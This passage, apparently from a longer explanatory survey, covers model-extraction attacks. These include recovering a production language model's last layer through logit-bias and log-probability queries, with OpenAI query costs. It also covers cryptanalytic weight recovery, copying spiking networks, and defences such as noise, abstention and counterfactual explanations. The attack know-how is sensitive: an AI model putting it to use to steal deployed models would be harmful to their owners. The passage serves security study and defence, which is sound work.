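A large language model has too many parameters to solve for them all, but its last layer is linear. The model converts a prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The results, called logits, determine how likely each token is to come next. The hidden width h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA family, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

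Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B. An attacker who has seen A and B needs only the first two logits of C to work out the other two. The same holds for every later prompt, because two numbers determine each hidden state. The rank of the table, the number of rows that aren't combinations of earlier rows, therefore goes 1, 2, 2, 2 as prompts are added and stops rising at the hidden width.

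Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) using Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 answers added a new dimension, and later answers added none. Rounding errors keep later answers from being exact combinations of earlier ones, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the sizes of the dimensions (the singular values). The estimate was within one of the nominal width for five of the six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, with an estimate of 757 and a nominal width of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that its hidden states do use only 757 dimensions.

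The same answers also let the attacker recover W multiplied by an unknown invertible h × h matrix. They can't determine W itself, because doubling every weight and halving every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged, as would any other invertible mixing of the h dimensions in W that is reversed in the hidden states.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The attackers could use the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and read off their logits relative to the reference, so one row of the table above takes many queries. Finding the width h takes at least h prompts with h logits each. At four logits per query, that is about h²/4 queries, or about 262,000 for a width of 1,024.

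| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

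OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped these attacks. An attacker who can still set biases can search for the bias at which one token overtakes another, much as the fraudster halves the range of amounts. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. Removing the bias option stops the attacks, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding spurious dimensions filled with weak random noise. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide, so an attacker would see a clean plateau at the wrong width.

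The attack recovers only the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because the computation before the last layer is non-linear.

### Recovering every parameter

Exact recovery of all the parameters has succeeded only for small networks, mostly ones built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where some unit switches on or off. The orientation of a crease reveals that unit's weights up to a scale and a sign. Once attackers have the sign, they can move on to the next layer.

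Cryptographers began applying their methods to this problem in 2020. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the first attack needed a manageable number of queries but an exponential search for the signs, and later work removed the need for that search. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier methods had recovered weights in networks of three layers at most, because deeper layers often gave fewer usable equations than unknowns.

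Attackers who receive only labels can't see the creases in the output, but the decision boundary bends where it crosses one. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used these bends to extract networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, and believe they are the first to do so for trained deep networks without any inside access. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each, and the attackers knew the architecture and could send any input with high numerical precision. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't measure how well they agree on real pictures.

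Exact recovery is still mostly theoretical for the components of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the directions of hidden weights in one kind of component, but only if the attacker can choose that component's inputs and see its raw outputs.

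A surrogate trained on answers improves gradually, but exact recovery proceeds weight by weight, and some weights may stay out of reach however many probes the attacker sends. To measure the weight between two units, Ito and colleagues look for points where the later unit is just switching while the earlier one is on. For some pairs no such point exists, and they have to infer the weight from creases in the following layer. In experiments by Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (*Extraction meets Distillation*, 2026), the attackers recovered none of the units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even with access to its gradients and internal activations. When they replaced ReLU with a variant that still passes a weak signal for negative totals, they recovered between 51 and 57 units.

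## Classifiers that answer at random, abstain or explain

A defender can influence how fast an attacker learns, and where the learning stops, by adding noise to the answers, refusing some queries, or returning an explanation with each label. Some models give noisy answers even though nobody intended the noise as a defence. Spiking neural networks, which engineers study because they save energy on small devices, pass information between units as brief pulses. In one common design, the network converts a picture into pulses over ten time steps, and at each step every pixel fires with a probability equal to its brightness. The same picture therefore produces different pulses each time and may get different labels.

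### Copying a network that changes its answers

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, trained a spiking and a conventional network for each of three image classification tasks and tried to copy both using only the labels they returned. To measure how consistent the spiking network was, they sent it each input 25 times and counted how often it gave its most frequent label. The average is an upper limit on fidelity, because even the best possible copy, which always predicts the most likely label, disagrees with the network whenever the network gives another one.

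| Task | Ceiling on test pictures | Ceiling on random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.7% | 63.6% |
| Clothing | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 80.9% | 54.7% |

Their simplest attack starts with 100 labelled pictures. In each round, the attacker trains a surrogate, shifts every picture slightly in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error, and queries the black-box model on the shifted pictures. The number of labelled pictures doubles each round until the attacker has used 102,400 queries.

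On digits, both copies started at about 72% agreement with their targets on test pictures. The copy of the conventional network reached 89.8% after 800 queries and 96.3% at the end. The copy of the spiking network peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, sixteen times as many, then fell to 85.9% on average by the end. Noise on the test pictures can't explain this plateau, because it would still allow 99.7% agreement. Moshruba and Parsa suspect that the copy later gets worse because the altered pictures it trains on drift away from real digits, which makes the network's answers less steady and gives the copy more and more wrong labels.

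On random pixels, agreement with the spiking network levelled off at 40 to 44%. This is well below the limit set by the noise, which is 63.6% by Moshruba and Parsa's own figures, although they write that the surrogate reaches that limit within a few thousand queries. The conventional network has no noise, yet its copy matched it on only about 60% of random inputs, so the curves probably flatten mostly because it is hard to guess what a network does with inputs unlike any real picture. The test also adds some disagreement, because half of the random pixels were negative, and the spiking network for digits treats negative pixels as black while the surrogate doesn't.

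An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each picture five times and keeping the most frequent answer. If a picture gets one label 70% of the time and a second label the rest of the time, the majority of five answers is the first label 84% of the time. The same query budget then covers only 20,480 different pictures.

| Copying the digit networks | Agreement, test pictures | Targeted evasion |
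|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Spiking network, one answer per picture | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Spiking network, majority of five | 90.2% | 12.0% |

In targeted evasion, the attacker alters a picture until the surrogate assigns it to a chosen wrong class, and the real network then does the same. Voting raised the success rate of these attacks sixfold but did not change fidelity, so a defender who measured only fidelity would have concluded that repeating queries did not help the attacker. Voting also prevented the late decline, which supports the explanation that noisy labels caused it.

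The remaining six-point gap on test pictures is unexplained, and it doesn't appear on the other two tasks. On clothing, the copies of both networks did about equally well, and on photographs both attacks failed, with agreement below 40%. The surrogate had the same architecture as the conventional target, which may have given that copy an advantage. Each comparison also depends on a single trained network of each type. Moshruba and Parsa tested voting only with their simplest attack. A stronger one achieved 50% targeted evasion against the conventional digit network and 15% against the spiking one, and nobody knows whether voting would close that gap too.

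### Noise that does not average out

Voting works because the network draws fresh noise for every query. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, study what a defender gains by making the noise in different answers depend on one another. Their service returns a number, such as a risk score. They compare only defences with the same utility loss for honest users, defined as the average squared difference between the true answer and the one returned.

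Suppose the score depends on one feature and changes no faster than some fixed rate as that feature varies, and the noise has a constant variance. With independent noise, the squared error of the best copy falls like n^(−2/3) after n queries, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many queries. The defender can instead correlate the noise, so that the correlation between two answers k queries apart falls slowly, like k^(−γ). With γ = 0.2, the error falls only like n^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as many queries. Honest users see errors of the same size in both cases.

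The extreme case is to add the same offset to every answer. Further queries never remove it, and Wang and colleagues prove that, against one common learning method, no defence with the same utility loss does better by more than a constant factor. But the result depends on measuring the copy against the true scores. A copy that has learned the offset gives the same answers as the service, so a thief who wants to resell the service can offer what paying customers already get.

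A defender who knows how the attacker learns can do more damage. If the attacker fits a polynomial and chooses its degree from the data, the defender can shape the noise to look like a higher-degree polynomial. The attacker then fits too complicated a curve, and its error can exceed the honest users' loss by a factor that grows with the number of queries. The proof assumes that the attacker draws its queries from the same distribution as honest users, so it doesn't cover an attacker who builds inputs from scratch.

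### Abstaining on 30% of queries

A filter can also decline to answer. For example, the bank might hold a payment for review instead of accepting or rejecting it. Classifiers that abstain usually do so near the decision boundary, where they are least certain. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) gives a standard construction, in which the classifier withholds its label whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. *Playing it Safe* (2019) examines a rule that refuses every input within a set distance of the boundary. This should stop many attacks while turning away few customers, because an input that an attacker has altered usually only just crosses the boundary, while most natural inputs should lie far from it if the classifier is robust.

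*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, a preprint by Madhava Gaikwad, argues that the same rule can help an attacker who doesn't yet know where the boundary is. For example, suppose a bank's filter has a single secret limit of $400, payments are spread evenly up to $1,000, and the bank may abstain on 30% of them. It could decide at random for each payment, or it could abstain on the payments closest to the limit, between $250 and $550.

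A fraudster who knows the limit wants the largest payment the filter will accept. If the bank randomizes its answers, a $399 payment gets through 70% of the time, so the fraudster needs 1.4 attempts on average. If the bank abstains near the limit, no payment above $250 gets through without a review.

A random abstention gives no information to a fraudster who doesn't know the limit, so a probe at $500 gains 0.7 bits on average instead of 1. If the bank instead abstains on amounts near the limit, an abstention at $500 means that the limit is within $150 of that amount. The probe then has three informative outcomes, with chances of 35%, 35% and 30%, and gains 1.58 bits on average.

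Gaikwad points out that this difference matters little with a single threshold. If abstentions depend on coin tosses, the fraudster halves the interval as before and repeats any probe that gets no answer, so ten answers take about fourteen probes. Under the other rule, the fraudster probes $500, gets an abstention, and then repeatedly halves the interval below it to find the amount at which acceptances turn into abstentions. That edge is exactly $150 below the limit, and finding it to within a dollar takes nine more probes. A fraudster who doesn't know the width of the zone can find both edges and use the midpoint, which takes 19 probes in total.

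The general result concerns larger families of classifiers. Let d again be the VC dimension of the family, and let ε be the share of ordinary inputs on which the copy may disagree with the filter. Then, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the attacker needs

- on the order of d/ε queries in the worst case if the filter abstains at random
- on the order of d log(1/ε) queries if it abstains near the boundary

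For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2,000 queries compared with about 130. Abstaining at random on 30% of queries also multiplies the first count by 1/0.7, because the attacker has to replace the lost answers.

The gap is a worst-case result. The full expression for random abstention contains the disagreement coefficient in place of 1/ε, and that coefficient stays small for linear classifiers on data with a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve. Both counts are then on the order of d log(1/ε), and Gaikwad notes that the gap disappears. Many deployed filters are linear, so the worst case may be rare in practice.

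The gap can be real for the subscription card, whose filter accepts only payments within an unknown $10 band. With random abstention, a fraudster who probes at random waits 143 probes on average for the first acceptance, instead of 100. If the filter instead abstains on the 30% of payments nearest to the band's edges, it abstains on a stretch of $300 around the band. The fraudster hits that stretch after about three probes and can find its ends by halving. (The filter also abstains on every payment inside the band, so the cardholder's own subscription goes to review each month.)

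The theorems are less certain than the example. The fast rate requires an abstention zone about as narrow as the precision the attacker wants. In the proof for a single limit and ε = 0.01, the bank abstains on about 1% of payments, so the proof doesn't cover the 30% rule. When the zone is much wider, an abstention locates the boundary only to within the zone's width. The attacker can do better only by finding a sharp edge, as the fraudster did above, and Gaikwad doesn't rely on real filters having one.

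The slow rate has a more serious problem. Its proof uses d inputs that rarely occur in ordinary traffic and have independent labels. An attacker who waits for them to turn up needs on the order of d/ε queries, but the attacker in the preprint can send any input, including those d. The search that achieves the fast rate also halves on labels, and an abstention only ends it early, so it should succeed under random abstention with about 43% more probes. The d/ε rate therefore seems to describe an attacker who draws queries from real data rather than a fraudster who makes them up.

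A bank cannot protect itself well against both kinds of attacker by mixing the rules, abstaining by coin toss on a share λ of queries and near the boundary on the rest. With a 30% abstention budget, an attacker who knows the boundary needs 1/(0.7λ) attempts, which is 2.9 for an even mixture and 14 for λ = 0.1. For an attacker learning the boundary, the even mixture multiplies the fast rate by only 2.9. To force the learner to the worst-case rate, the bank would have to toss coins on all but a fraction ε of queries, which would leave it almost no protection against an attacker who already knows the boundary.

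### Returning the nearest accepted input

A bank that refuses a payment or a loan may have to explain why. A counterfactual explanation gives the customer the closest input that would have received the other answer. That input lies on the decision boundary, so it reveals much more about the model than an abstention does.

The earlier spam filter blocks a message if twice the percentage of capitals plus the percentage of links exceeds 70. The spammer's message has 30% capitals and 50% links. If the filter measures closeness by straight-line distance, its explanation is the nearest message on the boundary, which has 14% capitals and 42% links. Capitals fall by 16 points and links by 8. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so this 2 to 1 ratio is the ratio of the weights. The boundary message also gives the threshold, 2 × 14 + 42 = 70, so one answer is enough to recover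 the entire filter.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any linear model, with any number of features, provided that the distance is smooth. Some common distances are not smooth. For example, if the filter measures closeness by the sum of the changes, the nearest message has 10% capitals and still has 50% links. This gives one point on the boundary and shows that capitals weigh at least as much as links, but many lines fit both facts. With p features, p + 1 such counterfactuals are enough to determine the model, unless the attacker's first input lies on the boundary.

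For evasion, one counterfactual is enough with either distance. The message with 10% capitals is the least altered one that gets past the filter when every percentage point of change counts equally. The spammer in Nelson and colleagues' method used several rounds of probes to try to get close to it. A service that returns exact counterfactuals gives every rejected sender the solution to the evasion problem.

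Gaikwad tested how much counterfactuals speed up copying a hidden model on seven tasks. The hidden model was always a logistic regression, and in four tasks it classified text that a fixed language model had converted into 384 numbers. One attacker received labels for random inputs, and another also received the nearest counterfactual for each input. The table gives the ratio of the two attackers' query counts when they reached 98% fidelity.

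| Task | Features | Hidden model's accuracy | Queries without counterfactuals, relative to with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | 68 | 79% | more than 25 times |
| Type of question | 384 | 89% | 40 times |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 384 | 83% | 200 times |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 78% | 200 times |
| Sports news | 384 | 98% | about 5 times |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 784 | 99.5% | about 5 times |
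| T-shirt or pullover | 784 | 94% | about 10 times |

The factor of 200 comes from a comparison with random queries, although the abstract presents it as a comparison with a published label-only attack. That attack, ActiveThief, queries the inputs for which its surrogate model's predictions are least certain. Gaikwad ran it only on the income task. After 1,000 queries on that task, copies trained with random queries disagreed with the hidden model on 2.4% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for ActiveThief and 0.1% for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals therefore did better than ActiveThief, but by much less than a factor of 200.

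In another respect, the test understates the leak. The models were linear and the counterfactuals used straight-line distance, so by the theorem of Otto and colleagues a single query should have been enough to copy the model. On the income task, the copy still disagreed with the hidden model on 1.8% of inputs after 200 queries. Gaikwad's attacker fitted a logistic regression to the returned points and ignored the fact that the line from a query to its counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. The knees in these curves therefore reflect the attacker's method more than the information in the answers. The test also doesn't show that abstaining near the boundary speeds up copying, because no filter in it answered an extraction query by abstaining.

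Counterfactuals can also expose models that aren't linear. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reconstructs decision trees and ensembles of trees exactly from optimal counterfactuals. Magara and colleagues object that few real services return the nearest counterfactual within a box chosen by the attacker, as the attack requires.

### What other explanations contribute

Many services explain a prediction by listing the features that mattered most. In earlier work, an attack called Autolycus used such lists to choose its next queries and copied models well with few queries. That result did not show whether the explanations had revealed anything about the model or had only helped the attacker choose queries.

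Magara and colleagues separated the two on six datasets and five types of model. They studied SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation tools that rank features by their influence on a prediction. LIME also divides each numeric feature into bins and reports which bin the input falls in, for example "rainfall between 65 and 95". Autolycus changes the top-ranked features and uses the edges of the reported bin as starting points for the new values.

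The rankings did not help the attacker on average. When the attacker changed randomly chosen features instead of the top-ranked ones, fidelity was 0.16 percentage points higher with SHAP and 0.64 higher with LIME, both well within the margin of error. Individual results varied widely. On a mushroom dataset, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points when the hidden model was a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points when it was a logistic regression.

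Starting from the bin edges, rather than moving each feature by one unit from its current value, raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset that matches crops to soil and weather. But by default LIME puts its edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, the values that split it into four equal parts. The edges depend on the data and not on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without querying the service. In the twelve cases where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges did as well as the service's, and on the crop data one example of each crop was enough to compute them. The service's edges did better, by about five points, only when the attacker had no examples of most classes.

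When the service withheld its bin edges, the fidelity of Autolycus's copy of a logistic regression on the crop data fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. Using its own bin edges and random features, the attacker brought fidelity back to 82.3%. Adding more varied queries and a midpoint search raised it to 91.6% without explanations. A defender who tested only the published attack would have mistaken its plateau for a limit on what an attacker can learn.

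These results cover one family of attacks on tabular data. Rankings and counterfactuals also disclose very different information, because a counterfactual reveals exactly where along a feature the answer changes and a ranking does not.

### What honest users pay

The effect of spiking networks on accuracy depends on the task. On digits, the spiking network was slightly more accurate than the conventional one (99.2% compared with 98.5%). On photographs, it was less accurate (72.6% compared with 80.2%), and about one answer in five differed from the label it usually gave for the same picture. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the spiking units rather than the randomness. An honest user can also take a majority vote, but this requires five times as many queries.

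Random abstention affects everyone equally. Under the 30% rule, the bank holds three in ten payments for a coffee, though it has no doubt about any of them. If it makes a new random decision at each attempt, 9% of customers fail twice in a row. It could instead keep its first decision on each payment, but then retrying would help neither the customer nor the fraudster.

A filter that abstains near its decision boundary answers the clear cases and refuses all the doubtful ones, where it would have made more mistakes anyway. For one photo classifier, *Playing it Safe* reports that a narrow abstention zone reduced errors on attackers' inputs by more than it increased them on natural ones, counting an abstention on a natural input as an error. In Gaikwad's simulation of attackers who already knew the boundary, abstaining near it stopped every attack, while abstaining at random 30% of the time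 stopped none. But the zone was wide enough to include 90% of the inputs in the test pool, so the filter would have refused to decide most cases.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses classifiers that can abstain, and they do so more often on difficult tasks. In its experiments on copying, however, they always had to return a label, because otherwise an attack might fail merely because the model had refused to answer. A manual review, a request for documents and an invitation to try again look the same to someone copying the filter, but they take up very different amounts of a customer's time. A provider could also use abstention to turn away people it doesn't want to serve, and *Confidential Guardian* proposes cryptographic checks against this abuse.

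Withholding counterfactuals denies refused customers the most useful thing they can get, a statement of what to change. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* notes that many services use counterfactuals to meet transparency requirements, and Otto and colleagues add that explainability rules push banks towards linear models, which counterfactuals expose most completely. A bank can instead give less revealing explanations. For a model with 20 features, explanations that change one feature at a time raise the number of queries needed for a complete copy from 1 to 21, and "spend $120 less" is probably easier to follow than twenty small adjustments. The bank can also return robust counterfactuals, which stay valid if the customer misses the target slightly. These require a somewhat larger change from the customer and raise the count to 42. Even 42 is far fewer than the 384 label-only probes that Chen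 and colleagues' method needs for 25 features, so a bank that gives exact explanations for a linear model can't expect to keep the model secret.

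## Image and text classifiers copied with neural networks

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high is a list of 150,528 numbers. Choosing those numbers at random produces coloured noise, and a classifier's answers about noise are almost useless for training a copy. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a copy on a classifier's answers to 100,000 noise images. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the copy agreed with it on 10.6% of real photographs, about the rate expected from guessing. The classifier had rarely given some of the labels to noise images, so the copy never learned to recognise those classes.

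Attackers who want to copy image or text classifiers mostly collect real pictures or sentences from public sources and choose which to send to the hidden model. This is pool-based selection with a neural network as the surrogate. The pool can be unrelated to the hidden model's task. Pal and colleagues used one pool of everyday photographs from the public ImageNet collection to query classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs and road signs, and one pool of Wikipedia text to query three text classifiers.

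### One round of choosing

Their loop works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of inputs from the pool, called the seed, and query the hidden model on them.
2. Train the surrogate on all the answers so far.
3. Run the surrogate on every input not yet queried, and note the probability it gives to each class.
4. Use those probabilities to choose the next batch, query it, and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker uses 2,000 for the seed and 1,400 in each of ten further rounds. The answers to the remaining 4,000 form a validation set for deciding when to stop training. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch in every round.

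In step 4, the uncertainty rule picks the inputs whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy. The spread rule, which Pal and colleagues call K-center, picks the input whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of the nearest input already queried. The boundary rule (DFAL) alters each input until the surrogate changes its label, and picks the inputs that needed the smallest alteration. The attacker then queries the original inputs, not the altered versions.

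Suppose the hidden model recognises three road signs, and the attacker can query two more pictures from a pool of five. The surrogate's predictions for the pictures already queried are all close to either (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) or (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The example uses squared distances, and it replaces the size of the alteration, which can't be computed from probabilities alone, with the gap in probability between the two most likely classes.

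| Picture | Stop | Give way | Speed limit | Entropy, bits | Distance to nearest queried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.58 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| E | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The uncertainty rule picks A and E. Their probabilities are nearly the same, so the second answer may add little to the first. The boundary rule picks B and A. The spread rule picks C, adds it to the queried pictures, recalculates the distances and then picks A. No rule picks D, which looks just like pictures the attacker has already queried.

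The surrogate gives C a 90% probability of showing a speed limit, so two of the rules don't select it, even though no queried picture resembles it. Entropy measures the information gain only if the probabilities reflect everything the attacker doesn't know. Here they come from a single surrogate, which can give a wrong label a high probability. The spread rule is a crude protection against this. Pal and colleagues also tried a combined rule, which shortlists inputs close to the boundary and then spreads its choices over the shortlist.

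### The margin over random choice

Pal and colleagues compared the uncertainty and spread rules with random choice on six hidden classifiers, using five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. They tried the boundary and combined rules only on the three image classifiers, because the method for altering inputs is hard to adapt to text. The attacker knew the type of network but saw only labels. This table gives the percentage of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the hidden model. The whole pool was 120,000 pictures or 89,000 pieces of text.

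| Hidden classifier | Random, 10,000 | Spread, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Spread, 30,000 | Whole pool | 100,000 noise inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 20.6 |
| Small photographs | 63.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 10.6 |
| Road signs | 67.7 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 93.7 | 45.5 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.5 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 75.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.7 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 53.2 |
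| News topics | 74.5 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 35.5 |

The spread rule beat random choice in 28 of the 30 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The combined rule, which Pal and colleagues emphasise, came first in 8 of the 15 image experiments, but its average margin over random choice on images was 1.8 points, the same as the spread rule's. Uncertainty, the oldest and simplest rule, gained 1.9 points on text but only 0.4 on images, where it did worse than random choice in 6 of the 15 experiments.

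These curves are already fairly flat, so a two-point lead in agreement can save many queries. On news topics, the spread rule did as well with 20,000 queries as random choice did with 30,000. On the MR reviews, 15,000 well-chosen queries did as well as 25,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for small photographs, and at 25,000 queries the spread rule was slightly behind random choice.

These savings are uncertain because the table gives one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs. On the IMDB reviews, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the number of randomly chosen queries rose from 15,000 to 20,000. More data should not make a copy four points worse, so the drop is presumably noise, and it is larger than most of the margins over random choice. The consistency across 30 comparisons suggests that the average advantage is real,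 but the size of any single margin means very little.

Other choices mattered more than the rule for choosing queries. Using public data instead of noise raised agreement by tens of points on five of the six tasks. The exception was the MR reviews, perhaps because even a random string of words contains some that sound like praise or blame. With 10,000 queries, agreement on small photographs rose from 64.2% to 77.3% when the attacker saw scores instead of labels, nearly as much as it rose from tripling the number of queries. Doubling the number of rounds, which let the attacker reconsider more often, raised agreement by less than a tenth of a point on two of the three image tasks.

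A year earlier, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, found something similar with a different way of choosing queries. The hidden models they copied recognised general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of an eye disease, and returned a probability for every class. The copies recovered between 81% and 97% of the hidden models' accuracy. In a trial on a commercial image service, about $30 of queries was enough to make a reasonable copy.

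The adaptive method chooses pictures by the labels that public collections already attach to them, such as "goldfinch" or "stapler", rather than scoring each picture individually. After each batch, it shifts its choices towards labels whose pictures brought rewards. It rewards confident answers from the hidden model, variety among those answers, and answers that the surrogate had predicted badly. Against the bird classifier, with ImageNet as the pool, the method came to favour goldfinches, house finches and juncos, although it had no information that the task was about birds.

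Orekondy and colleagues report that the adaptive method had difficulty significantly outperforming random choice when the pool was ImageNet or another general collection. It did save queries, and raised test accuracy by up to 4.5%, when the pool also contained pictures from the hidden models' own tasks. One possible reason is that the 200 probabilities returned for a random picture already provide a lot of information, even if the picture is unrelated to the task. If so, finding relevant pictures is worthwhile only when the pool contains some that are very close to the real task.

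### A thousand calls a day

*Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker with far fewer queries than the tens of thousands used in the attacks described so far. The target was an online service that classifies text as subjective or objective and allows 1,000 free calls a day. Collecting 5,000 labelled tweets for training and 5,000 for testing took ten days, and the resulting copy disagreed with the service on about 13% of tweets.

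Shi and colleagues then started again with 100 tweets for training and 100 for testing. The active attacker ran new tweets through the copy and sent the service only those that scored near the copy's threshold between the two labels. A second attacker sent the same number of random tweets. They report error rates separately for each label, and these percentages fit only a test set of 74 subjective and 26 objective tweets, so one can convert them into error counts.

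| Training tweets | Disagreements in 100, active choice | Disagreements in 100, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 324 | 28 | 31 |
| 679 | 24 | 30 |
| 1,107 | 19 | 31 |

The advantage of active choice grew from three tweets to six and then to twelve. With only 100 test tweets, a difference of three could easily be chance, but twelve probably isn't.

The random column is odd, though, because a thousand extra tweets barely improved that copy, while 5,000 random tweets had been enough for 13% in the first experiment. Shi and colleagues chose the settings of the smaller network, which had ten units per layer, when they had only 100 training tweets, and those settings may have suited the larger random samples badly. The advantage therefore grew largely because the random baseline barely improved. Pal and colleagues found no such growth. The spread rule's average lead was 2.6 points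 at 10,000 queries and 1.9 at 30,000, and it fluctuated in between.

### What the attacker already has

All these attackers start with some material, if only a large collection of natural pictures. Shafran and colleagues tried to separate the value of this material from that of the queries. Their simplest attacker holds a random share of the hidden model's training inputs, without the labels, and queries the model only on those inputs. When the hidden model was a classifier of small photographs with 95.5% accuracy, an attacker with a tenth of the training set (5,000 pictures) produced a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and one with half the set reached 92.1%. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same shares produced copies with 77.9% and 81.9% accuracy, compared with the hidden model's 83.6%.

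They then let the attacker add queries made of random pixels or photographs from other collections, until the total number of queries matched the size of the original training set. An attacker with 1% of the training pictures improved by up to 50%, while one with half of them improved by at most 1.4%. When they varied the number of added queries, the gains were again limited in most cases, and were smaller the more training data the attacker held.

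The second, more ingenious control is a hidden model that returns its true prediction only when it is confident. Otherwise it returns a plausible but wrong answer, which stays the same for similar inputs. Most genuine inputs get true predictions, while the attacker's substitute inputs mostly get false ones. Extra queries helped much less against this model, and some attackers ended up with worse copies than if they had sent none, because they had learned boundaries that existed only in the false answers. The effect was weaker for the language task, where ordinary Wikipedia sentences resembled the real inputs closely enough to get true predictions.

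This experiment shows that queries about unrelated pictures help only if the model's behaviour on them is connected with its behaviour on real inputs. Ordinary classifiers seem to have this connection, since the copies made with ImageNet pictures worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a defender could do than of what attackers face now.

Their estimate that only 0.00001% of random images resemble real data is also less reliable than it sounds. They counted an image as resembling real data if the model was more than 90% confident about it, after adjusting the model to be less confident in general. Without the adjustment, 59% of random images passed the same test.

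In a third comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained the attacker's copy on the hidden model's full probabilities, on its labels alone, or on the true labels. The three copies were almost equally good, so they conclude that the hidden model is little more than a labelling service, and not always the cheapest one. They estimate that labelling 60,000 small photographs commercially costs about $2,400. One published attack uses no real data. It trains a generator to produce images for which the outputs of the copy and the hidden model differ. This takes 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than commercial labelling only if a query costs less than $0.00012. At the $0.0001 that Amazon charged per prediction, the attack would have been slightly cheaper.

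This seems to contradict Pal and colleagues, who found scores far more useful than labels, but their attacker had no training data. In Shafran and colleagues' results, probabilities helped mainly when the attacker's inputs were poor. Using probabilities instead of labels raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2% for an attacker with 1% of the training data plus random pixels, but only from 81.3% to 82.6% for one with 10%.

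Jagielski and colleagues checked this at a much larger scale. Their hidden model was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and their attacker had access to ImageNet. The table shows how often the copy matched the hidden model when allowed five guesses per image.

| Surrogate trained on | 130,000 pictures | 1.3 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's public labels | 85.0% | 95.1% |
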